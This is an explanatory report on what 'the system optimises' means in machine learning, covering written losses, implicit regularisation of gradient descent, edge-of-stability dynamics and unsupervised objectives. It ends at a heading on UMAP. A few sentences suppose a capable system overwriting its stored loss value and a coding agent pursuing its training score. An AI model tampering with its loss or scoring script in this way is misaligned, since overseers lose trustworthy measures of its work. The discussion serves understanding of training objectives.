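# What a machine learning system optimises, and what that says about its goals

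## Three things that "what the system optimises" can mean

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Programmers write a template for the program with these numbers left blank, and an automatic procedure called training fills them in from data. Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes training as a search through candidate programs, one for each setting of the parameters, to find one that scores well on a large number of examples. Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) treats "objective function", "cost function", "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent names for the scoring formula, except that designers want a reward to be high and a loss or cost to be low.

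People discussing AI often say that a system "optimises" its loss, or that a language model's objective "is" to predict the next word, and then draw conclusions about the system's goals. Such a sentence can be a claim about a formula in a file, about what happens to the parameters during training, or about what the finished program does when it runs. A very small system is enough to show how these claims differ.

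### A spam filter and one step of its training

Suppose a filter counts the suspicious words in each incoming email ("winner", "free", "urgent") and outputs a probability that the email is spam. If the probability is above 0.5, the email goes to the spam folder. The simplest sensible design is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce as the building block of neural networks. The filter has one feature, the number of suspicious words x, and two parameters, a weight w and a constant b, called the bias. It computes a score z = wx + b, then converts z into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

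To set w and b, the designers need a set of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a loss function, a formula that measures how far the filter's output is from the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single email is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the filter gave to the correct label. If the email is spam and the filter gave "spam" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At 0.99 the loss would be about 0.01, and at 0.01 it would be about 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. The loss on the whole set is the average over the emails.

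Gradient descent is the standard way to lower that average. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. A parameter's slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. Each step of gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope. The learning rate, which the designers choose, sets how far.

For logistic regression with cross-entropy, the slope for w is (p − y)x and the slope for b is p − y, where p is the filter's probability of spam and y is the label (1 for spam, 0 otherwise). If the spam email contains two suspicious words and the parameters are w = 0.5 and b = 0.386, the score is 1.386 and p is 0.8. The slopes are then (0.8 − 1) × 2 = −0.4 for w and −0.2 for b. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 0.54 and b to 0.406. The same email now gets a score of 1.486, a probability of about 0.815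 and a loss of about 0.204. Training repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a batch of several hundred examples at once.

"Trained to minimise the loss" slightly overstates what this procedure does. The loss of logistic regression is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest point. Jurafsky and Martin note that the loss of a multi-layer neural network has no such guarantee, and that gradient descent on it may never find the lowest point. Training does reliably move the parameters towards lower loss from wherever they started.

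### Three questions about the same filter

"What the system optimises" can mean the formula the designers wrote down, which this report calls the written loss. Here it is the average cross-entropy on the labelled emails, and anyone with access to the training code can look it up. The written loss already differs from what the designers care about, the number of misfiled emails. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls a trainable formula of this sort a surrogate for the error count.

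The effective objective is the quantity that the updates in fact lower, if there is a single such quantity. For the spam filter, it is very nearly the written loss. The small difference comes from the length of the steps. Gradient descent measures the slope at the start of a step and then moves in a straight line, although the slope has changed by the end of the step. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) works out the effect of this using backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis.

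The argument is short enough to give. Let E be the written loss, θ the parameters, h the learning rate, ∇E the gradient, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change as the parameters move. With infinitely small steps, the parameters would glide along a smooth path, and after a time h they would stand at

θ − h∇E + (h²/2)H∇E + smaller terms.

One real step of gradient descent puts them at θ − h∇E. The two differ by a term in h². Now look for some other loss whose smooth path does land where the real step lands. An extra push of −(h/2)H∇E along the way cancels the h² term, and that push is exactly the downhill direction of (h/4)‖∇E‖², where ‖∇E‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. So the real steps follow the smooth path of

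E + (h/4)‖∇E‖²

more closely than they follow the smooth path of E. The error in one step is of order h³ instead of h². *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) describes gradient descent as implicitly minimising this modified loss, which biases learning towards paths where the slopes are gentle.

In the spam example, the squared slopes add up to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, so the extra term is 0.025 × 0.20 = 0.005, compared with a written loss of 0.22. This correction isn't needed to predict what a spam filter will do. But the term grows with the learning rate, and it also depends on how the training data are fed to the model. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives one modified loss for training on the full dataset at every step and a different one for training on small batches. Two teams could therefore write the same loss,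 choose different batch sizes, and end up lowering slightly different quantities. In some other training methods, the updates differ much more from the written formula, and there may be no single quantity that they lower.

Finally, "what the system optimises" can mean what the trained model pursues after training, when its weights are frozen. The spam filter pursues nothing. When an email arrives, the program counts words, multiplies, adds, applies the sigmoid and compares the result with 0.5. It cannot compute its cross-entropy, because that requires the correct label, which nobody has supplied. *Logistic Regression*, the lecture slides for Jurafsky and Martin's chapter, makes the same distinction between training, which uses cross-entropy and gradient descent, and test time, when the program applies the learned weights and returns the more probable label.

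Even during training, the computer does not have to calculate the loss, because it can compute the gradient without it. Jurafsky and Martin list the calculation as an optional step, included mainly so that people can follow progress. In the worked example, the slopes came from (p − y)x, which has no logarithm in it, and w and b would have changed by the same amounts if the computer had never calculated the loss of 0.22.

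If the spammers switch from "winner" to "refund", the filter gives their emails a lower probability of being spam. If somebody labelled the new emails and calculated the cross-entropy, it would be much higher than before, but the filter would still count "winner". A system that had low loss as its goal would have some way of responding, and this filter has none. It is connected to the loss only through its past training, in which updates that reduced the loss gave the weights their present values.

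A model's goal here means an outcome that the trained model's behaviour is organised to bring about, if there is one. Saying that a two-parameter filter "aims" to catch spam is harmless if everyone knows that this is shorthand. Whether a model has a goal becomes a real question for a program that plans, such as a chess engine or an AI agent that writes and runs code for hours. When something blocks such a program's first route, it often finds another to the same outcome. It then makes sense to ask what that outcome is, and it need not be minimising the written loss.

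Rudner and Toner instead distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants, say a robot that moves a mug without breaking anything), the design specification (the proxy the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system does in the real world). Their design specification is the written loss. Their scheme covers the designer's wishes, which the three questions above mostly leave aside, but it does not account for a gap between the formula and the updates, and it covers only observed behaviour, not the goals behind it. Behaviour is evidence about a model's goal, but two programs with different goals can act alike as long as they never meet a situation where those goals require different actions.

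### How the word "loss" slides

Part of the confusion comes from the word "loss", which has at least four uses in writing about AI. It is easy to switch between them without noticing.

"The loss" can refer to events in a machine or to a mathematical function, and both uses are clear enough. An engineer who says "the loss pushed the weights around all night" means that code ran and numbers in memory changed. If the same engineer says "the loss is convex", they are describing a function, which has its properties whether or not a computer ever evaluates it.

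"This loss captures what our users want" is more ambiguous. It might mean that a filter can reach a low loss only if users' inboxes are clean, or that training on this formula will produce a filter that keeps them clean. The second meaning is a prediction about training, and it depends on the data and the model's design as well as the formula. Someone who finds that a formula scores bad behaviour well can say so directly, as in "a filter that bins every invoice would still get a low loss on these emails", so that a colleague knows what to fix.

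The statement "the model is out to keep its loss down" is about motives, and taken literally it has at least two readings. The model might care about the number stored at some location in memory, or about its predictions matching the labels. A capable system would have a reason to overwrite the number if it had the first motive, but would gain nothing by doing so if it had the second.

Someone can move through all four uses in a series of remarks that are each reasonable on their own. They might say that the loss fell overnight, that cross-entropy is lowest when the right labels get high probability, that the loss therefore captures what we want, and that the filter is therefore trying to keep its loss down. The first remark is a fact about a computer, the second is a fact about a function, and the third is a hope about the design. The fourth attributes a motive to the filter, and the first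 three give no evidence for one.

### Where the score comes from

The spam filter uses supervised learning, where the score comes from comparing the model's output with an answer someone attached to the input beforehand. Cotra gives ImageNet as an example, a collection of pictures that people labelled with words such as "bicycle" or "Beagle".

In unsupervised learning, nobody attaches answers to the examples. The score comes from the data alone, often from how well the model predicts one part of an example from the rest. Language models are first trained this way. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, predicting the next word is classification with one class for each word in the vocabulary. The score can therefore be the same cross-entropy used for the filter, with the word that actually came next as the label.

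In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, produces samples, such as pictures of faces. A second network, the discriminator, learns at the same time to tell these samples from real ones, and its output determines the generator's score. Each network's loss depends on the other's current parameters, so the standard for scoring each one keeps changing during training.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, in a game or on a computer, and the reward is a score that depends on the outcome. In Cotra's game example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. No one supplies the correct move, and the reward typically scales the updates to the model, which make some actions more likely and others less likely.

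### Why the question matters

People infer what a model will do, and what its goals are, from the objective its designers trained it on. Rudner and Toner advise policymakers to do a version of this by asking, for any proposed system, what objective its designers specified and "what kinds of perverse behavior could be incentivized by optimizing for that objective".

There are good reasons for the habit. One of their cases is a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The company trained it on the résumés of people it had hired in the past. The written objective amounted to "resembles our earlier hires", who were mostly men, and the tool marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Someone who considered the objective and the data together could have predicted this kind of problem, but the objective alone would not have been enough. The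 engineers took several months to discover it.

There is also a general reason to expect the inference to work. Training keeps correcting behaviour that leads to a high loss, so a model trained on a wide range of examples will probably score well on further examples of the same sort. But this may not hold for examples of a different sort. Suppose two spam filters have equally low loss on the training emails, but one relies on suspicious words and the other on the hour of sending, because all the spam in the training set arrived at night. The written loss does not distinguish the two filters, yet they give opposite answers on a spam email sent at noon.

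Guessing wrong about what a spam filter optimises leads to a cluttered inbox. When an agent acts on its own, what its developers watch for depends on their guess. Developers who believe that a coding agent pursues the score it got in training will guard the scoring script, while those who believe that training left it with a collection of habits that don't aim at the score will spend their time finding out what the habits are.

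## The view that the written loss is what gets optimised

The most straightforward view is that the system optimises the formula its designers wrote down, and that we can learn most of what matters about the result from that formula. This view is strongest for supervised learning, where anyone can read the loss in the code, its value falls during training, and a different loss produces a different system.

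The clearest evidence that training reliably lowers the loss comes from cases where there is nothing to learn. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". They then trained ordinary image classifiers on these labels without changing the training settings. One classifier, a small version of the Inception network, learned to give every training picture its random label, and training took only modestly longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, with about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reproduced 95.2% of them.

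Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* illustrates the effect of changing the loss with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that with a different reward function, the same program would learn suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces, and would pursue this opposite goal with superhuman skill. This is a thought experiment, and it concerns a reward rather than a loss. Suicide chess also has different rules about captures, so the reward would not be the only change. Still, the prediction is hard to doubt, and the spam filter is a simpler example of the same effect. If the labels "spam" and "not spam" are swapped in the training set, the same code will learn to throw away legitimate mail.

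### Brains as loss minimisers

Some researchers extend the view to brains. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, studies how the cortex might do something equivalent to backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a neural network. According to Byrnes, Richards holds that thinking about the cortex should start from the idea that it runs a learning algorithm, which adjusts parameters over a lifetime to minimise one or more loss functions. Byrnes agrees, and estimates that well over 90% of the brain's volume is devoted to this kind of learning. He thinks the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is more or less fixed by the genes and supplies the losses, which correspond roughly to innate drives. He expects that a machine with the brain's learning algorithms but different losses would lack human inclinations such as friendship and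 norm-following.

The comparison shows that objective functions are useful for organising research on a learning system. It is weaker evidence that the loss determines the outcome, because nobody has the brain's loss written down. Byrnes says that everyone accepts sensory prediction error as one of the brain's losses, but that neuroscientists have mostly neglected the losses behind motivation. If an animal's behaviour doesn't fit a proposed loss, a researcher can propose another, which isn't possible for a spam filter because its loss is specified in code.

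A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that a system's architecture (how its parts are laid out and connected) has much more effect than its loss on whether it is dangerous. Byrnes replied that the loss matters far more than whether a network has 96 layers or 112. But he agreed that nobody can work out what a reinforcement learning agent will do from its reward function alone. They would also need to know, for example, whether it plans using a model of the world.

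### The loss as a substitute

The designers of a spam filter want it to misfile few of next month's emails. They train it to minimise cross-entropy on last year's emails, which differs from their aim in both the measure and the data.

The filter is trained on cross-entropy instead of its number of mistakes because gradient descent needs a slope. If w rises from 0.5 to 0.5001, almost certainly no email crosses the 0.5 threshold, and the number of mistakes stays the same. The slope of the error count is therefore zero nearly everywhere. Cross-entropy responds to every small change in a probability, and it also limits the number of mistakes. The filter can misfile an email only if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 or less, and the loss on that email is then at least −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. So if the average loss is 0.01, the filter misfiles at most 1.4% of the training emails.

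When the loss is higher, the two measures can rank two filters differently. Suppose one filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on nine emails out of ten, and 0.001 on the tenth. It makes one mistake, and its average loss is 0.70. Another filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on eight emails and 0.4 on the other two. It makes two mistakes, but its average loss is 0.59, so it is the better filter by the written loss.

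The difference in performance between training data and new data can be much larger. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the small Inception network classified 100% of the training pictures and 85.75% of the unseen test pictures correctly. A plainer network with three layers of 512 units also reached 100% in training, but only 52.39% on the test pictures. The identical training scores gave no sign of the gap of 33 percentage points between the two networks' test scores.

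### What a step of finite length follows

The written loss needs the correction derived earlier for finite steps, even if it is meant only to describe what the updates lower. The modified loss is L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², where L is the written loss and η is the learning rate.

When L = θ²/2, with a single parameter θ and η = 0.1, the slope is θ, so one step takes θ to θ − 0.1θ, or 0.9θ. Continuous descent on L for the same length of time multiplies θ by e^−0.1, or 0.9048. The modified loss is 0.525θ² and its slope is 1.05θ, so continuous descent on it multiplies θ by e^−0.105, or 0.9003. The correction therefore reduces the error from 0.0048 to 0.0003.

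In this example both losses are lowest at θ = 0, so the correction affects only the speed. Barrett and Dherin's *Implicit Gradient Regularization* shows that the written and modified losses always share their global minima, if the loss can reach zero at all. But a model with more parameters than it needs has many such minima, and the correction can influence which one training reaches. Their smallest example is a model that computes abx from an input x, with parameters a and b and loss (y − abx)²/2. Every point on the curve ab = y/x has zero loss. The modified loss works out as

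L × (1 + (η/2)x²(a² + b²)),

which adds a larger penalty when the parameters are large. In their experiments, larger learning rates led to points on the curve where a² + b² was smaller. All the points on that curve give the same outputs, since only the product ab matters, so the choice makes no difference to what this toy model does. In a large network, two settings with zero training loss can give different answers to new inputs.

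The correction also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same modified loss for plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), Adam's correction involves roughly the sum of the absolute slopes instead of their squares, and it typically works against reducing that sum.

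Other optimisers carry over part of their earlier steps, a technique called momentum. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that, on the full dataset, this is roughly plain gradient descent on a modified loss. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, give a general method for such cases. They replace the past parameter values in the update formula with the current ones, then add a correction term, which can be read as a change to the loss. They find that this memory of past steps works against regularisation, the pull towards gentler or simpler solutions, in AdamW (a variant of Adam) but not in Lion, a newer optimiser. They offer this as an explanation for reports that models trained with Lion do better on new data.

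### When the steps become unstable

These corrections work best while steps are short relative to how fast the slopes change. Neural networks often stop meeting this condition during training. For the loss L = Sθ²/2, where S is the curvature, one step multiplies θ by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.1 and S = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step moves θ across the minimum to a point further away on the other side. This happens whenever S exceeds 2/η, which here is 20. In a network, the threshold applies to the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

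*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sharpness tends to rise during training, for reasons nobody has fully explained, until it reaches 2/η. In one run, with a learning rate η of 0.01, it got there after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then began to oscillate more and more widely, and the loss went up. The sharpness suddenly dropped below the threshold and the oscillations died down, whereas textbook theory predicts that the parameters would diverge. For the rest of training the network stayed near the threshold, in a regime called the edge of stability, while its loss fell unevenly over the long run.

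The reason is in the third-order terms of the loss, which standard analyses leave out. Suppose the parameters are displaced by a distance x from their average path, along the most sharply curved direction u. To second order in x, the gradient there is

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where L, S and their gradients take their values on the average path. The middle term changes sign as the parameters bounce from side to side, so it averages out. The last term contains x², which is never negative, so it accumulates. Its effect is to make each step move downhill on the sharpness as well as on the loss, and larger swings make this effect stronger.

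Averaging over the bounces gives a smooth path that Cohen and colleagues call the central flow:

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Here σ² is the average of x², and at the edge of stability it takes whatever value keeps the sharpness at 2/η. Following the downhill direction of L, after removing the part that would raise the sharpness, gives the same path. Across six kinds of small network, this flow generally stayed close to the real path of gradient descent, while plain continuous descent on L drifted away. Barrett and Dherin's correction helped slightly before the threshold and failed after it, where most of the discrepancy arises.

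Barrett and Dherin also added an explicit penalty on the gradient to the loss, and took the resulting improvement in test accuracy as support for their account. Cohen and colleagues suspect that such results have a different cause, because an explicit penalty also lowers the sharpness at which training becomes unstable, and so strengthens the effect that Cohen and colleagues' theory describes.

The central flow of gradient descent fits the view that the written loss is what gets optimised fairly well. Cohen and colleagues prove that the written loss, L, never rises along this flow, so it falls steadily beneath the jagged loss curve. It falls no faster than it would under plain continuous descent from the same point, because part of the downhill direction is unavailable.

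The learning rate determines which minima training can settle in. *Rod Flow* (2026) illustrates this with the loss √(1 + (xy)²), where x and y are both parameters. Every point on either axis has the lowest possible loss, 1, but the sharpness at (x, 0) is x². With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle where x² exceeds 20, so it bounces until it reaches a flatter part of the valley. Continuous descent instead stops at the first minimum it reaches.

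The case is less clear for optimisers that adapt their step size. Cohen and colleagues studied Scalar RMSProp, a simplified relative of Adam with one step size for all the parameters. Near the edge of stability, it behaves on average as if it took steps of size 2/S, where S is the current sharpness, on a loss with a sharpness penalty. The learning rate that the designers set affects only the strength of the penalty. The equations for this optimiser do not immediately suggest any quantity that always falls, as Cohen and colleagues note, though one may exist.

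Later work has refined this account without restoring the view that training simply optimises the written loss. The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, whereas *Edge Flow* (2026) lets the size of the swings lag behind and so reproduces the way real sharpness overshoots the threshold. *Rod Flow* tracks pairs of successive positions as the two ends of a rod. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends this to eight optimisers, including Adam and two forms of momentum. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) finds that a central flow for Adam is only 10% to 40% further from the real path than the rod flow.

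It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. Cohen and colleagues used at most about 1,000 training examples and computed every step from all of them, while practical training uses a random batch at each step. They say it is unclear whether training on random batches follows any single smooth path. Their flow was also less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error, and less accurate at high learning rates.

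### Many functions with zero training loss

Even if training did nothing except drive the written loss to zero, that would not determine what the trained model computes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of values in each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, with 3,072 values each. A network with about 123,000 parameters could therefore label every training picture correctly and every test picture wrongly. Its training error would be zero, the same as the best classifier's. The small Inception network, which had 1.6 million parameters, succeeded in fitting random labels, which shows that networks people use have this kind of flexibility.

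It also undermines the explanation that trained networks usually do well on new data because they can only represent simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network with that limit would have had a high training error on random labels.

Something other than the training loss must determine which of the functions that fit the training data the network learns. Architecture is clearly part of it, given the gap between Inception and the plainer network. Common safeguards against overfitting play a smaller part. When Zhang and colleagues removed random cropping of the pictures and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters, Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The optimiser matters too. Zhang and colleagues show that in linear models, stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches, ends on a solution with small weights,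 although the loss contains no term for their size.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that models with equal loss can contain different internal algorithms, and that the structure of the data influences which one develops. They draw on a theory in which the solution with the smaller value of

nℓ + λ ln n

is more probable. Here n is the number of examples, ℓ is the average loss and λ measures complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a λ lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, its extra loss costs 10 and its simplicity saves 69, so the worse-scoring solution is favoured. With 100,000 examples, the extra loss costs 1,000 and the saving is only 115. The theorem is about Bayesian inference, which weighs all the parameter settings at once. Whether gradient descent makes the same trade is a hypothesis.

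### The defenders' reply

Someone who holds the view can accept these results as corrections and reply that the written loss, L, is still the main determinant of what gets optimised. The gradient penalty and the sharpness penalty are both calculated from L. The gradient penalty leaves the zero-loss solutions where they were, and the sharpness penalty still lets L fall along the averaged path. This reply seems right for plain gradient descent on a full dataset, which is well described as minimising the written loss within the region where its steps are stable.

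The reply is less convincing about the trained model. Training Inception on random labels instead of the true ones lowered its test accuracy from 85.75% to 9.78%, which is about chance, while training the plainer network on the true labels gave 52.39%. The labels had the larger effect, which favours the defenders if "the loss" includes the data it is averaged over. Their view is harder to defend if "the loss" means only the formula, because training with the same formula produced both a useful classifier and one no better than chance. The architecture's effect is also too large to call a small correction. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would behave in new kinds of situation.

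## Unsupervised learning has a loss, but its purpose lies outside the loss

Zhang and colleagues had labels for their test pictures, so they could see how little a perfect training score guaranteed. In unsupervised learning, researchers often have no correct answers to check against. For example, a biologist who sorts ten thousand cells into types usually has no list of the correct types.

Most unsupervised methods have an explicit loss in their code, although there are harder cases, such as BYOL, an image method whose updates don't seem to follow any single loss. The code doesn't show why designers chose a particular loss. Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, describe the aim as learning about data "without a particular task in mind". They point out that a network trained only to output "dog" can ignore the background of a photograph, even though some other task might need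 it. They want representations (the internal vectors a network computes from its inputs) that will be useful for many tasks. Designers can't score a network on tasks nobody has thought of yet, so they pick a loss they can compute and hope that lowering it produces useful structure.

### Clustering four points

K-means is a standard method for sorting data into groups. Its loss is the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its group, where the centre is the average position of the group's points. Suppose we want two groups from the points (0,0), (0,1), (3,0) and (3,1).

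Splitting left from right gives centres at (0, 0.5) and (3, 0.5). Every point is 0.5 from its centre, so the loss is 4 × 0.5² = 1. Splitting top from bottom gives centres at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1). Every point is then 1.5 from its centre, so the loss is 4 × 1.5² = 9, which makes this split much worse.

If someone converts the horizontal measurements from millimetres to centimetres, 3 becomes 0.3. The loss for splitting left from right is still 1, because all the distances in that split are vertical. The loss for splitting top from bottom falls to 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, so minimising the loss now selects that split instead, although the objects haven't changed.

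The spam filter doesn't have this problem. If its designers counted suspicious words in tens, a weight ten times larger would give the same probabilities, and the labels would still determine which emails were spam. K-means has only the measurements, with no labels to determine which grouping is right. Its loss is well defined, and no step of the usual procedure raises it. But whether the result is the grouping someone needed depends on their choice of units and what they wanted the groups for.

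### Maximum likelihood and next-token prediction

Many unsupervised models assign probabilities to data. Maximum likelihood is the rule of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of −ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gives to example x. If p is the distribution the data really come from, this average approaches the cross-entropy of p and q, which splits into two parts:

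−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

Language models use this loss on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "mat" three times in four and "sofa" otherwise. The entropy is 0.562. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so its divergence is the difference, 0.131. A perfect model would still have a loss of 0.562, because nobody can predict the word with certainty.

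This is the clearest case in unsupervised learning, because any fall in the expected loss reduces the distance from the true probabilities by the same amount. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a language model's predictions should converge to the true probabilities if there is enough data, the network is flexible enough, and the optimisation works. But people often hope that the model has also found the hidden causes behind the data.

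### Hidden factors that the data do not determine

Some researchers have tried to train networks to learn disentangled representations, in which each number stands for one factor, such as the size or brightness of a shape. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can learn such representations from the data without further assumptions.

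A simple case shows why. Let a be size and b be brightness, and suppose they vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Define two new numbers:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Like a and b, u and v are independent and follow standard bell curves. A program that draws pictures from a and b could instead start from u and v, work out a and b, and draw the same pictures. Both descriptions give every picture the same probability, so they have the same likelihood on any dataset. Yet changing u alone changes both the size and the brightness. The bell curve is a special case, because two independent standard bell curves together look the same from every direction, but the theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. For each such set, there are infinitely many fully entangled alternatives.

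Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models to see how much the choice of loss matters in practice. They compared six methods on seven datasets, with six settings of each method's main penalty and 50 random seeds per setting. All the models had the same architecture. On average, the choice of objective accounted for only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, the objective and penalty setting together accounted for 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The better models couldn't be reliably identified from their training losses, so a user without labels could not tell which runs had worked. Settings that had done best on one dataset and measure matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and measure.

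The theorem is about arbitrary data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, notes that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit. But those assumptions cannot come from the likelihood.

### What accurate prediction does determine

A language model's representations are more constrained than this might suggest, because of how the model computes its probabilities. The network turns the context x into a vector f(x) and has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to e raised to the dot product of f(x) and g(y). *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about such models. If two of them give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and their vectors span the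 whole space, then one model's representations are a linear transformation of the other's. The theorem rules out many differences between the models' representations, but it would not separate size from brightness, because turning a and b into u and v is itself a linear transformation.

Real models only come close to the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that this doesn't guarantee similar representations. Their construction can be illustrated with six labels whose vectors, each of length 20, point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. The network gives each picture a vector of length 1 that points exactly at its label. The dot product is 20 for the correct label and 10 for the two labels on either side, so those neighbours get a probability of about e^−10 each, and the loss is about 0.0001. The loss is the same whether "cat" sits beside "dog" or "truck", so two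 networks can arrange the labels in different orders and both have almost no loss, even with no linear map between their representations. The team found a similar mechanism in real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, some of which had similar accuracy but quite different representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks ended up more alike, so training may avoid many of the arrangements that the theorem allows.

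*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) shows that, under certain regularity conditions, an accurate model gives two tokens nearby vectors if they appear in similar contexts and distant vectors if they do not. The error in this relationship shrinks as predictions improve and is larger for rare tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, a model was trained only on next-token prediction, and the distances between groups in the model had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences in their contexts.

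This is consistent with the circle of labels. Each picture there has exactly one label, so no two labels share a context, and Wang's bound requires only that all the label vectors be far apart. In ordinary text, many words can fill the same gap, so accurate prediction constrains the arrangement of their vectors much more.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning gets its training signal from pairs. A program makes two altered copies of a photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing the colours, and a network called an encoder turns each copy into a vector. The network has to match each copy x with its partner x⁺ in a batch that also contains copies of other photographs. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is the cross-entropy on this matching task:

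−ln( e^s(x, x⁺) / Σⱼ e^s(x, xⱼ) ).

Here s is a score for how well two vectors match, and the sum runs over all the candidates. With 128 candidates and equal scores, the loss is ln 128, or about 4.85. If the partner's score is far above the others, the loss is close to zero.

The method is useful because its vectors help with other tasks, such as recognising objects, not because anyone needs to match crops of photographs. One popular explanation of why the vectors are useful relied on mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. With K candidates, ln K minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two copies' vectors, so people described the training as maximising mutual information.

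Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested this explanation on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained encoders to match the top half of each digit with its bottom half, then checked how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the top half's vector. In one experiment, they built the encoders so that the input could always be recovered exactly from the output, whatever the encoder's parameters. Training therefore could not increase the mutual information, but the classifier's accuracy still rose. They also trained an encoder of the same kind to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. The mutual information was still as high as it could be, but the classifier did worse than the roughly 85% it got on raw pixels.

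Other results point the same way. A more flexible score s gives a tighter bound on the mutual information, but encoders trained with the most flexible score barely beat raw pixels. Encoders trained with simpler scores did clearly better. The team also trained two architectures until their bounds had the same value. The convolutional network, which is designed for images, produced clearly better vectors than the plainer network, even though both reached about 94% when trained directly on labels.

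Training did improve the InfoNCE objective in these experiments, so the written loss fairly described the updates, but the explanation of why lowering it helps failed. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning works by placing matching examples closer together than non-matching ones, which doesn't require a good estimate of mutual information. This would also explain why, in speech recognition, taking the non-matching examples from the same speaker works better than taking them from all speakers, even though it breaks an assumption behind the mutual information bound. Tschannen and colleagues' own experiments were small, and they tested the vectors only with linear classifiers.

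In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) study when minimising a contrastive loss recovers the hidden structure. They treat each picture as a point on a hidden sphere, with the factors that produced it as coordinates. In their ideal case, a picture's partner can come from anywhere on the sphere, although nearby points are more likely, and the encoders with the lowest loss preserve all its distances. Real alterations reach much less of the sphere. For example, cropping and recolouring a photograph of a dog from the front will never produce the same dog from behind. They prove that with such gaps, an encoder that distorts the distances can have a strictly lower loss than any that preserves them, so better optimisation could make the encoder less faithful. They also derive a corrected loss that the faithful encoders minimise, but other encoders can minimise it too.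 Something else, such as the architecture, has to favour the faithful ones, and their CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that architecture matters more when the alterations are less varied.

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) gives a more encouraging theorem for models that predict their next internal state from earlier ones. At the optimum, the representation matches the true hidden variables up to stretching, rotating and shifting. But the theorem assumes, among other things, that the prediction errors follow a bell curve, and a low loss doesn't show that they do in a given dataset.

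### UMAP's published loss and its actual one

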